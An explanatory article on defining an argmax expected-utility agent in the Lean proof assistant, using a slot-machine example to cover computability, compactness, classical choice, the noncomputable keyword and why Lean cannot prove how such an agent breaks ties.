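# Noncomputable argmax agents in Lean: defining an expected-utility maximizer by classical choice

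## What is an argmax agent, and what must a reader know about Lean to follow its definition?

An argmax agent follows a rule for choosing actions whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other rule available to it. The name comes from *arg max*, the mathematical notation for the inputs at which a function reaches its largest value. A well-known example is AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No algorithm can compute AIXI's actions. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter measured how uncomputable they are.

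Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which means it can check mathematical proofs. Its users can define an argmax agent even when no program can find one, because Lean's axiom of choice lets them name a best rule once they have proved that one exists. To follow that definition, a reader needs some decision theory, some theory of computation, and an idea of how Lean separates proofs from data.

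### Histories, policies and expected utility

Leike and Hutter describe an agent and its surroundings as taking turns. At time $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set and receives a percept $e_t$, consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. A *history* is a finite, possibly empty list of these action-percept pairs. A *policy* is a function that maps each history to the agent's next action. An *environment* assigns a probability to each sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions. Percepts cannot depend on future actions, and Leike and Hutter also require that some program can approximate the probabilities ever more closely from below.

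A policy and an environment together determine how likely each course of events is, and so the policy has an expected utility

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and the discount weights $\gamma_t \ge 0$ have a finite sum. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards by a more general utility function on whole histories. Both papers also allow probabilities that add up to less than one, for environments that may break off, but nothing below depends on that.

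A small problem shows the definitions at work. An agent faces two slot machines, A and B. After each pull a light comes up green or red, and the payoff depends on the machine and the light:

| | green | red |
|---|---|---|
| machine A | 4 | 0 |
| machine B | 3 | 2 |

Machine B's light behaves like a fair coin. Machine A is either good or faulty, with equal probability. A good one always shows green, and a faulty one always shows red. The agent pulls twice. The first payoff has weight 1, the second has weight 0.8, and any later payoff has weight 0.

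The way to solve this is to start from the last pull.

- If the agent pulled A and saw green, A is good and will pay 4, while B pays 2.5 on average. It should pull A.
- If it pulled A and saw red, A will pay 0. It should pull B.
- If it pulled B, it has learned nothing about A, which is still worth 2 on average against B's 2.5. It should pull B.

Opening with A is therefore worth $2 + 0.8 \times (\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2.5) = 4.6$, and opening with B is worth $2.5 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 4.5$. The best policy opens with A, even though B has the higher expected reward on the first pull, because the light on A gives the agent information it can use on the second.

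Only five histories matter here (the empty one and the four of length one), so there are $2^5 = 32$ tables of instructions for the two pulls. Four of them reach 4.6, and they differ only in what they prescribe after an opening pull of B, which none of them makes. Leike and Hutter use a stricter notion of an optimal policy, which must do as well as possible after *every* history, including those it would never bring about itself. Only one of the four tables meets this standard. Even the strict notion leaves ties. If the weight of the second pull is 2/3 instead of 0.8, both openings are worth exactly 25/6. Either choice gives the same expected utility, but because such ties are possible, arg max is a set of policies, and speaking of "the" argmax agent means picking one member of that set.

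### More policies than programs

If the agent keeps pulling forever, there are $4^n$ histories of each length $n$, so we can list them all, shortest first, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ A policy picks A or B after each history. If we write 1 for A and 0 for B, policies correspond one-to-one with infinite sequences of bits. The set of these sequences is called *Cantor space*.

No list $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ contains every policy. Given any such list, consider the policy that at each $h_n$ pulls the machine $\pi_n$ does not pull there. It differs from each $\pi_n$ at $h_n$, so it is not on the list. This is Cantor's diagonal argument, and it shows that the set of policies is uncountable. The set of programs is countable, because each program is a finite string over a finite alphabet and all such strings can be listed by length. The encyclopedia entry *Computability Theory* applies the same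 counting argument to sets of natural numbers and concludes that almost all of them are undecidable. By the same reasoning, almost all policies have no program.

That fact is about the set of policies as a whole and implies nothing about the best policy, which for the two-pull problem is a table with five rows.

When there are infinitely many policies, there may be no best one. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and no discounting. It earns a reward only the first time it takes action 1, and if that happens at time $t$ the reward is $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step always earns a slightly larger reward, but waiting forever earns nothing. Policies can have values arbitrarily close to 1, but none attains 1, so the arg max is empty.

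With discounting, an optimal policy exists whenever the actions and percepts are finite in number, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum, by a theorem that Leike and Hutter cite. To see why, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two policies that agree on all histories shorter than $n$ produce the same first $n$ rounds with the same probabilities, so their values differ by at most $\gamma_{n+1} + \gamma_{n+2} + \cdots$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Some sequence of policies has values approaching the least upper bound of all values. Infinitely many of these policies share an action at $h_0$, infinitely many of those also share an action at $h_1$, and so on. The shared actions define a single policy whose value equals the least upper bound. In topological terms, the value is continuous on Cantor space, which is compact. Wyeth and Hutter use compactness and continuity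 to extend the result to every continuous utility function.

This argument proves that a best policy exists but gives no method for finding one. In particular, it doesn't show how to determine which action infinitely many policies share.

### Computable functions, the halting problem and computable reals

A function is *computable* if some program halts on every input and returns the right value. The inputs may be natural numbers or anything that natural numbers can encode, such as histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) lists "solvable", "decidable" and "recursive" as common synonyms. The definition requires only that a program exist, not that anyone has written it or could recognise it. Any function with finitely many inputs is therefore computable, since a lookup table is a program.

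The standard example of an *incomputable* function takes a program $p$ and an input $x$ and returns 1 if $p$ halts on $x$ and 0 if it runs forever. If a program $H$ computed this function, we could write a program $D$ that takes a program $p$, runs $H(p, p)$, loops forever if the result is 1, and halts if the result is 0. If $D$ halts when run on its own text, then $H(D, D) = 1$, so $D$ loops forever. If $D$ does not halt, then $H(D, D) = 0$, so $D$ halts. Both cases are contradictory, so $H$ cannot exist.

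This also gives a specific policy that no program computes, whereas the counting argument showed only that there must be many. Number all pairs of a program and an input 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let the agent pull A after a history of length $i$ if pair $i$ halts, and B otherwise. This policy is a well-defined function, but a program for it would solve the halting problem.

Expected utilities are real numbers, and a program cannot print all the digits of a typical real number. A real number is *computable* if some program, given $n$, returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of it. Equivalently, one program approaches the number from below and another approaches it from above, since we can run both until the gap between them is small enough. Wyeth and Hutter call a function "lower semicomputable" if a program can approximate its values from below, and "estimable" if its values can be approximated from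 both below and above.

A real number can have computable lower bounds that converge to it even if no program can approximate it to within any given error. Let $h$ be the sum of $4^{-i}$ over all pairs $i$ that halt. Running more pairs for more steps gives lower bounds that converge to $h$. But $h$ is at least 1/4 if pair 1 halts and at most 1/12 if it does not, so a rough approximation with a known error would decide whether pair 1 halts. A finer one would then decide pair 2, and so on for every pair. No program can decide halting for every pair, so none can approximate $h$ this way, and $h$ is an incomputable real.

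Even when two real numbers $x$ and $y$ are computable, a program may be unable to tell whether they are equal. A program that computes both to ever finer accuracy will eventually confirm that $x$ is greater than $y$ if it is, but if they are equal, it may keep refining forever without an answer. In the slot-machine problem, someone who knew the weight of the second pull only through approximations could discover that it lies above or below 2/3, but could not in general discover that it is exactly 2/3 and that the two openings tie.

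### Lean: terms, types and proofs

The reference manual for Lean describes it as an interactive theorem prover and a pure functional programming language, with one core language underneath both. The expressions of that language are *terms*, and each term has a *type*. The number `3` has type `Nat`, and a function from natural numbers to natural numbers has type `Nat → Nat`. For a newcomer the reading in *The Type System* of the Lean Language Reference is the helpful one: a type denotes a set and its terms denote the elements. The slot-machine problem and its best policy look like this:

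```lean
inductive Machine where | A | B
inductive Light where | green | red

abbrev History := List (Machine × Light)
abbrev Policy := History → Machine

def best : History → Machine
  | []             => .A
  | [(.A, .green)] => .A
  | _              => .B
```

The history leaves the payoffs out, because the machine and the light determine them.

Statements are types as well. The terms of a statement are its proofs, so to prove a theorem in Lean is to construct a term of the right type. Lean keeps statements apart from ordinary data by placing them in separate *universes*, which are types whose elements are types. `Type` contains `Nat`, `Machine` and `Policy`. `Prop` contains statements such as `3 > 2`, and false ones such as `2 > 3`, which have no proofs. If `value` gives the expected utility of a policy, then

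```lean
∃ p : Policy, ∀ q : Policy, value q ≤ value p
```

is a term of type `Prop`. It states that a best policy exists.

*Propositions*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes three rules for `Prop` that matter for the argmax agent. Any two proofs of the same statement are interchangeable. The compiler erases proofs, so compiled code contains none. With a few harmless exceptions, a definition that produces data may not take a proof apart and use what is inside.

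Lean's ordinary rules don't let a function extract an example from an existence proof, because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Suppose one person proves that some natural number is less than 10 by using 3, and another proves it by using 7. A function that extracted the number would have to return 3 for the first proof and 7 for the second. Since equal inputs give equal outputs, 3 would equal 7. For the same reason, a function can't extract a best policy under these rules from a proof that one exists, even if the proof constructs the policy explicitly.

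### The kernel, the compiler and three axioms

Two separate parts of Lean process a definition. The *kernel* is a small program that checks that each term has the type its author claims, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof by this check. The *compiler* translates definitions into code that a computer can run. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, in the Lean Language Reference, the compiler gets a recursive definition with its recursion intact, while the kernel gets a version in which more primitive constructions replace the recursion. Anyone who relies on a proof must trust the kernel, as the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, but only someone who relies on a running program must also trust the compiler.

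On top of the core language Lean adopts three axioms for ordinary mathematics, which Lean's *Axioms* states as follows (with some technical arguments omitted):

- `propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b`. Propositional extensionality: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`. Quotient soundness: when one forms a new type by gluing together elements that stand in a relation `r`, the glued elements really do become equal.
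- `Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α`. Choice: from a proof that a type has an element, one obtains an element.

Quotient soundness implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. A `Policy` in Lean is therefore determined entirely by its response to each input, so two programs with completely different code define the same policy if, given the same input, they always pull the same machine.

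Propositional extensionality and quotient soundness produce only proofs of equations, which the compiler erases along with all other proofs. They can still block the kernel's own rules for simplifying terms. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* gives an example in which a term equal to 0 is defined using a proof that two functions are equal. The kernel's rules get stuck on the term, but the compiled code returns 0.

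Choice is different because its output can be data. A proof of the statement `Nonempty α` carries no usable information about which element there is, yet `Classical.choice` takes that proof and returns an element of `α`. Lean postulates that this function exists, with no code to compute it. Imperial College London's course page *The axiom of choice* describes the axiom as a route from `Prop` to `Type`. Together with the other two axioms, it also implies the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

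The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a definition or theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. This list is its *axiom footprint*. A program can still run if its footprint includes choice. For example, one edition of the Lean Language Reference, in *Axioms*, defines a function `nextOdd` that returns its input if it is odd and the next number otherwise, together with a proof that the result is correct. The footprint contains all three axioms, but they occur only in the proof, so the function compiles and returns 5 for both 4 and 5.

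Lean requires the keyword `noncomputable` in front of any definition that takes its data from choice, as the argmax agent's definition will, because the compiler has nothing to translate. The keyword means that Lean can't compile that particular definition, which doesn't imply incomputability in the mathematical sense, where no program returns the right value on every input.

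## How does Lean define the agent without giving an algorithm?

To define the argmax agent in Lean, one first formalizes the compactness proof that a best policy exists. One more line then uses classical choice to select such a policy.

### Policies and their values as Lean terms

The code below sets up the slot-machine problem again, except that the agent now pulls forever. The code uses Mathlib, the large mathematics library that Lean's users maintain.

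```lean
import Mathlib

inductive Machine where | A | B
  deriving Inhabited, Fintype
inductive Light where | green | red
  deriving Fintype

abbrev History := List (Machine × Light)
abbrev Policy := History → Machine

instance : TopologicalSpace Machine := ⊥
```

The `deriving` lines make Lean prove that both types have finitely many elements and that `Machine` has at least one. The last line gives `Machine` the discrete topology, in which every set is open. Mathlib then automatically gives `Policy` the product topology, in which two policies are close if they agree on a long initial stretch of the list of histories.

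The next block defines expected utility.

```lean
noncomputable section

def expPay (prob : History → Machine → Light → ℝ)
    (pay : Machine → Light → ℝ) (p : Policy) : ℕ → History → ℝ
  | 0,     h => ∑ l : Light, prob h (p h) l * pay (p h) l
  | t + 1, h => ∑ l : Light, prob h (p h) l *
                  expPay prob pay p t (h ++ [(p h, l)])

def value (prob : History → Machine → Light → ℝ)
    (pay : Machine → Light → ℝ) (γ : ℝ) (p : Policy) : ℝ :=
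  ∑' t : ℕ, γ ^ t * expPay prob pay p t []

end
```

The number `prob h a l` is the probability of light `l` when the agent pulls machine `a` after history `h`. In our example, machine A shows green with probability 1/2 the first time the agent pulls it, and repeats that first colour on every later pull. The function `expPay` gives the expected payoff of a single pull made after the history `h` and `t` further pulls. If `t` is 0, it averages the payoff over the two lights. Otherwise it extends the history by one pull for each possible light and averages the results. The definition `value` starts from the empty history `[]` and adds up the payoffs of all pulls, weighting pull `t` by $\gamma^t$. The line `noncomputable section` lets Lean add the keyword `noncomputable` to any definition that needs it. `value` needs it because it uses the infinite sum `∑'`, which Mathlib defines by choice.

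With $\gamma = 0.8$, the weights after the first pull add up to 4. Pulling A first gives an average reward of 2. After that, the agent gets 4 per pull from A if A is good and 2.5 per pull from B if A is faulty, for an average of 3.25. The expected total is therefore $2 + 4 \times 3.25 = 15$, compared with 12.5 for always pulling B.

### Why the value is continuous

Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that $0 \le \gamma < 1$, and that two policies $p$ and $q$ agree on every history shorter than $n$. Write $e_t(p)$ for `expPay prob pay p t []`.

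Two such policies produce the same first $n$ rounds with the same probabilities. So $e_t(p) = e_t(q)$ for all $t < n$, and the first $n$ terms cancel:

$$|V(p) - V(q)| = \Big|\sum_{t=n}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(e_t(p) - e_t(q)\big)\Big| \le \sum_{t=n}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The inequality holds because each $e_t$ lies between 0 and 1. No smaller bound works for all problems, because if machine A always pays 1 and B always pays 0, a policy that always pulls A and one that switches to B after $n$ pulls differ in value by exactly $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $n = 20$, the bound is about 0.058, while the largest possible value is 5. For payoffs up to 4, as in the slot-machine problem, the bound is four times as large.

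The bound implies that $V$ is continuous. Given a policy $p$ and an error $\varepsilon > 0$, the bound is below $\varepsilon$ for some large enough $n$. Only finitely many histories, $(4^n - 1)/3$, are shorter than $n$, so the policies that agree with $p$ on all of them form an open set in the product topology. Every policy in that set has a value within $\varepsilon$ of $V(p)$.

### From a maximum to an agent

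The existence theorem takes continuity as a hypothesis, so it also covers utility functions that are not discounted sums.

```lean
theorem exists_best (v : Policy → ℝ) (hv : Continuous v) :
    ∃ p : Policy, ∀ q : Policy, v q ≤ v p := by
  obtain ⟨p, _, hp⟩ :=
    isCompact_univ.exists_isMaxOn Set.univ_nonempty hv.continuousOn
  exact ⟨p, isMaxOn_univ_iff.1 hp⟩
```

The hypothesis `hv` is a proof that `v` is continuous. The term `isCompact_univ` states that the whole space of policies is compact, and Lean derives this automatically. `Machine` is compact because it is finite, and `Policy` is a product of copies of `Machine`, one for each history. By Tychonoff's theorem, any product of compact sets is compact. The theorem is listed as `isCompact_univ_pi` in *Mathlib.Topology.Compactness.Compact* on LeanSearch, a search site for Mathlib.

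Mathlib calls `IsCompact.exists_isMaxOn` the extreme value theorem. It takes a compact set, a proof that the set is not empty (`Set.univ_nonempty`) and a proof that `v` is continuous on the set (`hv.continuousOn`). It gives a policy `p`, a proof that `p` lies in the set, and a proof `hp` that `v` reaches its maximum over the set at `p`. The code discards the first of these proofs with an underscore. The lemma `isMaxOn_univ_iff` turns `hp` into the statement that `v q ≤ v p` for every `q`.

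According to the source code in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Topology.Order.Compact*, Mathlib proves the theorem by first showing that a nonempty compact set has a least element, and gets greatest elements by reversing the order. In the version for greatest elements, the values that policies attain form a compact set, because continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets. Each attained value $x$ has a corresponding set of attained values that are at least $x$. If no value belonged to all of these sets, compactness would imply that one of them is empty. But the set for $x$ contains $x$, so none of them is empty. Some value therefore belongs to all of them and is the greatest, though the argument never produces a candidate that anyone could test.

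The agent now takes one line:

```lean
noncomputable def agent (v : Policy → ℝ) (hv : Continuous v) : Policy :=
  Classical.choose (exists_best v hv)

theorem agent_spec (v : Policy → ℝ) (hv : Continuous v) (q : Policy) :
    v q ≤ v (agent v hv) :=
  Classical.choose_spec (exists_best v hv) q
```

`Classical.choose` takes a proof that an object with a certain property exists and returns one such object. `Classical.choose_spec` proves that the returned object has the property. Here the property is being a best policy, so `agent_spec` states that no policy `q` does better than `agent`.

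Lean derives `Classical.choose` and `Classical.choose_spec` from the axiom `Classical.choice`, which only turns a proof that a type has an element into an element. Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* shows the derivation, starting from the type `{x // p x}`, whose elements are pairs of an `x` and a proof that `x` has the property `p`. A proof of `∃ x, p x` contains such a pair. Lean normally prohibits extracting the pair as data, but it permits using the pair to prove that `{x // p x}` is nonempty. Given that proof, `Classical.choice` returns a pair, which need not be the one in the original proof. `Classical.choose` gives the first half of the returned pair, and `Classical.choose_spec` gives the second.

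### When no best policy exists

`Classical.choose` can't produce an agent for a problem that has no best policy, because it needs a proof that one exists. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, with pulling A as the chosen action, an agent earns $1 - 1/t$ if it first pulls A at time $t$, and nothing if it never does. The policy that waits until time $n+1$ to pull A agrees with waiting forever on all histories shorter than $n$, but its value approaches 1 as $n$ grows, while waiting forever is worth 0. The value is therefore discontinuous at waiting forever, so `exists_best` does not apply. Discounting makes the value continuous. With weight $0.8^{t-1}$ on the reward at time $t$, the best time to pull A is $t = 3$, which is worth about 0.427, compared with 0.4 at $t = 2$ and 0.384 at $t = 4$.

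Discounting can't guarantee a best action when the set of actions isn't compact. Suppose the agent names a positive whole number $n$ once and receives $1 - 1/n$. There is no infinite future to discount, but $n + 1$ always gives a higher reward than $n$, so no choice is best. The extreme value theorem doesn't apply because the set of actions is infinite and therefore not compact in its discrete topology.

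Lean's users can still write a definition that covers every utility function:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def agentOr (v : Policy → ℝ) : Policy :=
  if h : ∃ p, ∀ q, v q ≤ v p then Classical.choose h else fun _ => .B
```

This picks a best policy if there is one and otherwise pulls B forever. An `if` in Lean needs a yes-or-no answer as data, and `open Classical` lets choice provide one for any statement. The definition therefore uses choice twice, once to decide whether a best policy exists and once to pick one. Lean's tutorial uses the same pattern to define an inverse for a function that need not reach every output.

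In Wyeth and Hutter's example, `agentOr` provably waits forever, which is the worst policy in the problem. An alternative is `Classical.epsilon`, which Lean's *Init.Classical* describes as the Hilbert epsilon function. Given a property, it returns something that has the property if anything does, and otherwise an unspecified element of the type. With `epsilon`, no Lean proof could show which policy the agent follows in this example. In both cases, proving that the agent is optimal requires assuming that a best policy exists.

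Default values cause a subtler problem when the definition mentions a supremum, or least upper bound. Mathlib writes the supremum of all values as `⨆ q, v q`. This expression must denote a real number, so by convention it is 0 when there is no least upper bound. If we change the reward in Wyeth and Hutter's example to $2^t$, the values have no upper bound, so Mathlib's supremum is 0. A policy that waits forever also has value 0, so it satisfies `v p = ⨆ q, v q`, and defining a best policy by that equation would give the worst one. The inequality in `exists_best` avoids this, because no policy satisfies `∀ q, v q ≤ v p` here. If some policy does satisfy it, the values have an upper bound, by a lemma that Loogle lists as `IsMaxOn.bddAbove`, and the supremum has its usual meaning.

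Infinite sums also have a default value, since `∑'` returns 0 when a series does not converge, and the inequality does not protect against this. With $\gamma = 1$ in the slot-machine problem, the sum diverges for every policy. Machine A is good with probability 1/2, and in that case every pull pays at least 2, so each pull has an expected payoff of at least 1. `value` is therefore 0 for every policy. A constant function is continuous, so Lean accepts the definition of `agent` and the proof of `agent_spec`, but every policy counts as best, including the one that pulls A forever after seeing red. To use the definition safely, one has to prove separately that the series converges, which is easy for bounded payoffs and $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

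### What can be proved about the agent

Anything that holds of every best policy follows from `agent_spec`. In the slot-machine problem with $\gamma = 0.8$, this settles the agent's behaviour on all histories that it can actually bring about. Take the first few pulls:

- `agent` pulls A on the empty history. A policy that opens with B earns 2.5 and then faces the same problem again, since B's light reveals nothing about A. It is worth at most $2.5 + 0.8 \times 15 = 14.5$, less than the 15 that opening with A can reach.
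- After A has shown green, it pulls A again. Pulling B once at that point would lose 1.5, with probability 1/2 and weight 0.8, so it would lower the policy's value by at least 0.6.
- After A has shown red, it pulls B. Pulling A once more would earn 0 instead of 2.5 and lower the value by at least 1.

As in the two-pull problem, the specification doesn't determine what the agent would do after an opening pull of B. Infinitely many histories now begin this way, and a best policy may prescribe either machine after each of them. So uncountably many policies are best, even though the agent's actual behaviour is determined. Lean can prove that `agent [(.B, .green)]` is A or B, but `agent_spec` doesn't determine which.

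Proving a stronger property in the existence theorem tells us more about the chosen policy. For example, Leike and Hutter require the policy to do as well as possible after every history. A policy chosen to meet this requirement provably pulls A after `[(.B, .green)]`, because pulling A next is still worth 0.5 more than delaying it. One would first have to prove that such a policy exists.

A few facts about `agent` do not come from its specification at all. One is that two proofs of the same existence statement lead to the same choice:

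```lean
example (v : Policy → ℝ) (h₁ h₂ : ∃ p, ∀ q, v q ≤ v p) :
    Classical.choose h₁ = Classical.choose h₂ := rfl
```

The proof is `rfl`, which means Lean's kernel treats the two sides as the same term. It does so because of *proof irrelevance*, Lean's rule that all proofs of a statement are interchangeable. Even if one proof constructs a policy that opens with A and another constructs one that opens with B, `Classical.choose` returns the same policy for both.

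The same holds for two properties that are equivalent without having the same wording:

```lean
theorem choose_congr {α : Type} {P Q : α → Prop} (h : P = Q)
    (hP : ∃ x, P x) (hQ : ∃ x, Q x) :
    Classical.choose hP = Classical.choose hQ := by
  subst h; rfl
```

Two properties that hold of exactly the same things are equal, by propositional extensionality and the equality of functions that agree on every input, so the theorem makes the choices equal too. For example, the utility functions $V$ and $2V + 3$ rank all policies alike, so the same policies are best for both, and Lean can prove that both define the same `agent`. The specification alone wouldn't prove this if several policies tied for best, because it would allow the two agents to be different policies among those tied.

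Lean's standard library uses this fact to derive the law of the excluded middle from choice, an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem. For a statement $P$, say that a statement has property $U$ if it equals True or $P$ holds, and property $V$ if it equals False or $P$ holds. Choice gives a statement $u$ with property $U$ and a statement $v$ with property $V$. If $P$ holds, every statement has both properties, so the properties are equal and $u = v$. By the definitions of $U$ and $V$, either $P$ holds, or $u$ is True and $v$ is False. In the second case $u \neq v$, so $P$ cannot hold, and therefore $P$ is either true or false.

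### Why nothing decides a tie

With $\gamma = 0.4$, the slot-machine agent has a tie on its first pull. Opening with A is worth $2 + \tfrac{0.4}{0.6} \times 3.25 = 25/6$, and so is pulling B forever. The agent can also pull B any number of times before it tries A and still get 25/6. Lean can prove that `agent` is worth 25/6, and that if it opens with A and sees green, it pulls A again, but Lean can't prove which machine the agent pulls first.

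To prove that a statement is unprovable, one can look for two models of Lean in ordinary set theory, one in which the statement is true and another in which it is false. Mario Carneiro constructed such models in his master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), and Bresolin and Mamino summarise the construction in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Each type becomes a set, and its terms become elements of that set. A false statement becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a set with a single element $\bullet$, which stands for all of its proofs. Terms that the kernel's rules make equal become the same set-theoretic object. Everything Lean can prove is true in the model.

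To interpret `Classical.choice`, the model needs a function that picks an element from each nonempty set. The model interprets every proof that a type is nonempty as $\bullet$, so the choice can depend only on the set. Nothing else restricts the choice, and *Interpreting global choice in type theory* (Carneiro, 2022) explains that the thesis can be read as describing a family of models, one for each choice function.

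We now take two of these models. Let $M$ be the set of best policies for $\gamma = 0.4$, each paired with $\bullet$ as its proof of being best. In the first model, the choice function picks a policy from $M$ that opens with A. In the second, the choice function picks a policy from $M$ that opens with B, but it agrees with the first choice function on every other set. $M$ is the same in both models because expected utilities involve limits, and a limit is unique, so every choice function picks the same one. Therefore `agent []` is A in the first model and B in the second. A Lean proof of `agent [] = A` or `agent [] = B` would make that equation true in both models, so neither proof exists.

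According to the abstract of Carneiro's thesis, reproduced in Broekhoff's *Don't trust, verify* (2025), Lean is consistent if set theory with certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, is free of contradiction. Carneiro wrote the thesis before the release of Lean 4, the current version. In a later paper, *Lean4Lean* (2024), he warns that his proof does not carry over directly because Lean 4 has extended the kernel's rules.

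The kernel has no rule for computing `Classical.choice`, so it treats the axiom as an unknown function. Carneiro shows how to replace it throughout a development with a variable $F$, which stands for an arbitrary function that picks elements from nonempty types. A proof that `agent []` is A would become a proof that it is A for every $F$. But if $F$ picks a policy that opens with A, changing $F$ at that one type gives another admissible function that picks a policy opening with B. So if Lean could prove how the agent breaks the tie, it would be inconsistent.

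Carneiro's replacement also shows which results hold without a fixed choice function. Suppose someone uses `agent` to prove a theorem that doesn't mention it, such as a bound on the best attainable value. Naming a particular best policy is then convenient but unnecessary. The proof works for every $F$, so the theorem needs only the assumption that some $F$ exists. Carneiro and van de Meent (2025) discuss this weaker assumption, which is equivalent to the usual axiom of choice in mathematics.

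How `Classical.choose` breaks a tie in one problem also doesn't constrain how it breaks ties in another. If we remove some policies from a problem but keep the one it picked, the set of best policies may shrink, and `Classical.choose` may then pick a different one. The axiom does not rule this out, although a human who chose this way would look inconsistent.

A fully determined agent requires a tie-breaking rule. One such rule goes through the histories $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ in order and, at each history, discards the remaining best policies that pull B if any remaining one pulls A. At every stage the remaining policies form a nonempty compact set, so at least one policy survives all the stages. Any two survivors agree at every history, so there is exactly one. `Classical.choose` then has a single policy to pick, and Lean can prove that the agent for $\gamma = 0.4$ opens with A. The rule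 does not provide an algorithm, because applying it requires determining at each history whether any remaining best policy pulls A there.

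## What does the noncomputable mark say about whether an algorithm exists?

Lean requires the keyword `noncomputable` before the definition of `agent` because its compiler cannot generate code from that definition as written. The keyword doesn't show whether an algorithm exists, since some marked definitions describe functions that a four-line program can compute, and some unmarked ones describe functions that no program can compute.

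### Which definitions need the mark

According to Lean's *Modifiers*, a page of the reference manual, a function needs the mark if it uses choice or excluded middle to produce data that affects its answer, or if it uses a feature that the compiler does not translate. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.29.0, from March, give a more exact rule. A definition needs the mark whenever it uses an axiom or another marked definition, apart from a few exceptions:

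- Uses inside proofs and types do not count, because the compiler erases both.
- Uses of a function do not count if someone has attached separate code to it with one of the attributes `extern`, `implemented_by` or `csimp`.
- If a function has the attribute `macro_inline`, the compiler pastes its body in before translating, and Lean inspects the pasted result instead.

The definition of `agent` needs the mark because it takes a policy from `Classical.choose`, which depends on an axiom. The theorem `agent_spec` depends on the same axiom but doesn't need the mark, because it is a proof. Every definition that uses the agent's actions as data also needs the mark. For example, `firstPull`, defined as `agent v hv []`, needs it even though its value is just one machine.

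Choice can enter a definition without appearing in its text. After `open Classical`, for example, Lean can decide the condition of an `if` by choice, as it does in `agentOr`. Lean's explanation of the compiler error lists this as a common hidden cause. In *Batteries and LEM*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Tiwari (2024) asked how to keep classical reasoning out of programs, and Kyle Miller replied with an example. Given a function `p : Nat → Bool`, he tried to define the truth value of "`p n` is true for every `n`". With an ordinary `if`, Lean reports that it can't find a decision procedure. With the tactic `by_cases`, Lean falls back on choice, and the compiler then requires the mark. In this case the mark is a good warning, because no algorithm can check infinitely many values of an arbitrary `p`.

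In other cases a small change makes the mark unnecessary. One of Lean's examples is a function that returns the content of an optional value, or some element of the type if there is no content. The function must get that element from choice if it assumes only `Nonempty α`, but it compiles without the mark if it assumes `Inhabited α`, which supplies a particular element as data.

### Computable functions that need the mark

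Buzzard (2021), in *noncomputable integer*, asked for an integer that Lean would make him mark. Gabriel Ebner suggested an `if` with a classical decision procedure. In current syntax, with a proof added, it looks like this:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def n : Nat := if ∀ x : Nat, x > 2 then 2 else 42

theorem n_eq : n = 42 := by
  unfold n
  exact if_neg fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
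```

The condition is false because 0 is not greater than 2, so `n` is 42. Lean accepts the proof but still requires the `noncomputable` mark, because the `if` gets its decision from choice. The compiler goes by how the definition is written, regardless of any proof about its value.

Every integer is computable, since some program prints it. That includes `Classical.choice inferInstance : Nat`, an arbitrary natural number that Miller offered in the same discussion. Carneiro added that Mathlib can prove that it is decidable whether such a number equals 0, because one of the constant answers "true" and "false" is correct and there is a program for each. Similarly, at the $\gamma = 0.4$ tie in the slot-machine problem, a one-line program prints whichever machine `agent []` is, even though no Lean proof can establish which program is the right one.

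A whole policy can also be computable despite the mark. In the slot-machine problem with $\gamma = 0.8$, only one policy does as well as possible after every history, and it is easy to program:

```lean
def rule : History → Machine
  | []                => .A
  | (.A, .green) :: _ => .A
  | (.A, .red)   :: _ => .B
  | (.B, _)      :: h => rule h
```

Histories list the oldest pull first, so `rule` looks for the first pull of A. If there was none, it pulls A. Otherwise it stays with A after green and switches to B after red. Suppose we prove that such a policy exists by presenting `rule`, and then define `strictAgent` by applying `Classical.choose` to that proof. Lean requires the mark on `strictAgent` because the compiler erases proofs, even though this one contains a working program. Since no other policy meets the requirement, we can also prove `strictAgent = rule` in Lean. If we tag that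 theorem with `csimp`, the compiler uses the code of `rule` wherever a program calls `strictAgent`.

### Recursors and the new compiler

Some definitions need the mark even though they use no axiom. For each data type, Lean generates a *recursor*, a function that expresses recursion over the type, and the kernel uses recursors to represent recursive definitions. In a discussion that nrs (2024), in *Lean metatheory*, started, Carneiro gave a small example:

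```lean
def foo : List Nat → Nat :=
  List.rec 0 (fun _ _ _ => 1)
```

The function `foo` uses `List.rec` to return 0 for the empty list and 1 for any other list. The compiler rejects `foo` because it has no code for `List.rec`. The same function written with `match` compiles. Carneiro explained that the code generator works with case distinctions and unrestricted recursion instead of recursors. Mathlib's command `compile_inductive%` generates the missing code, and `foo` then compiles.

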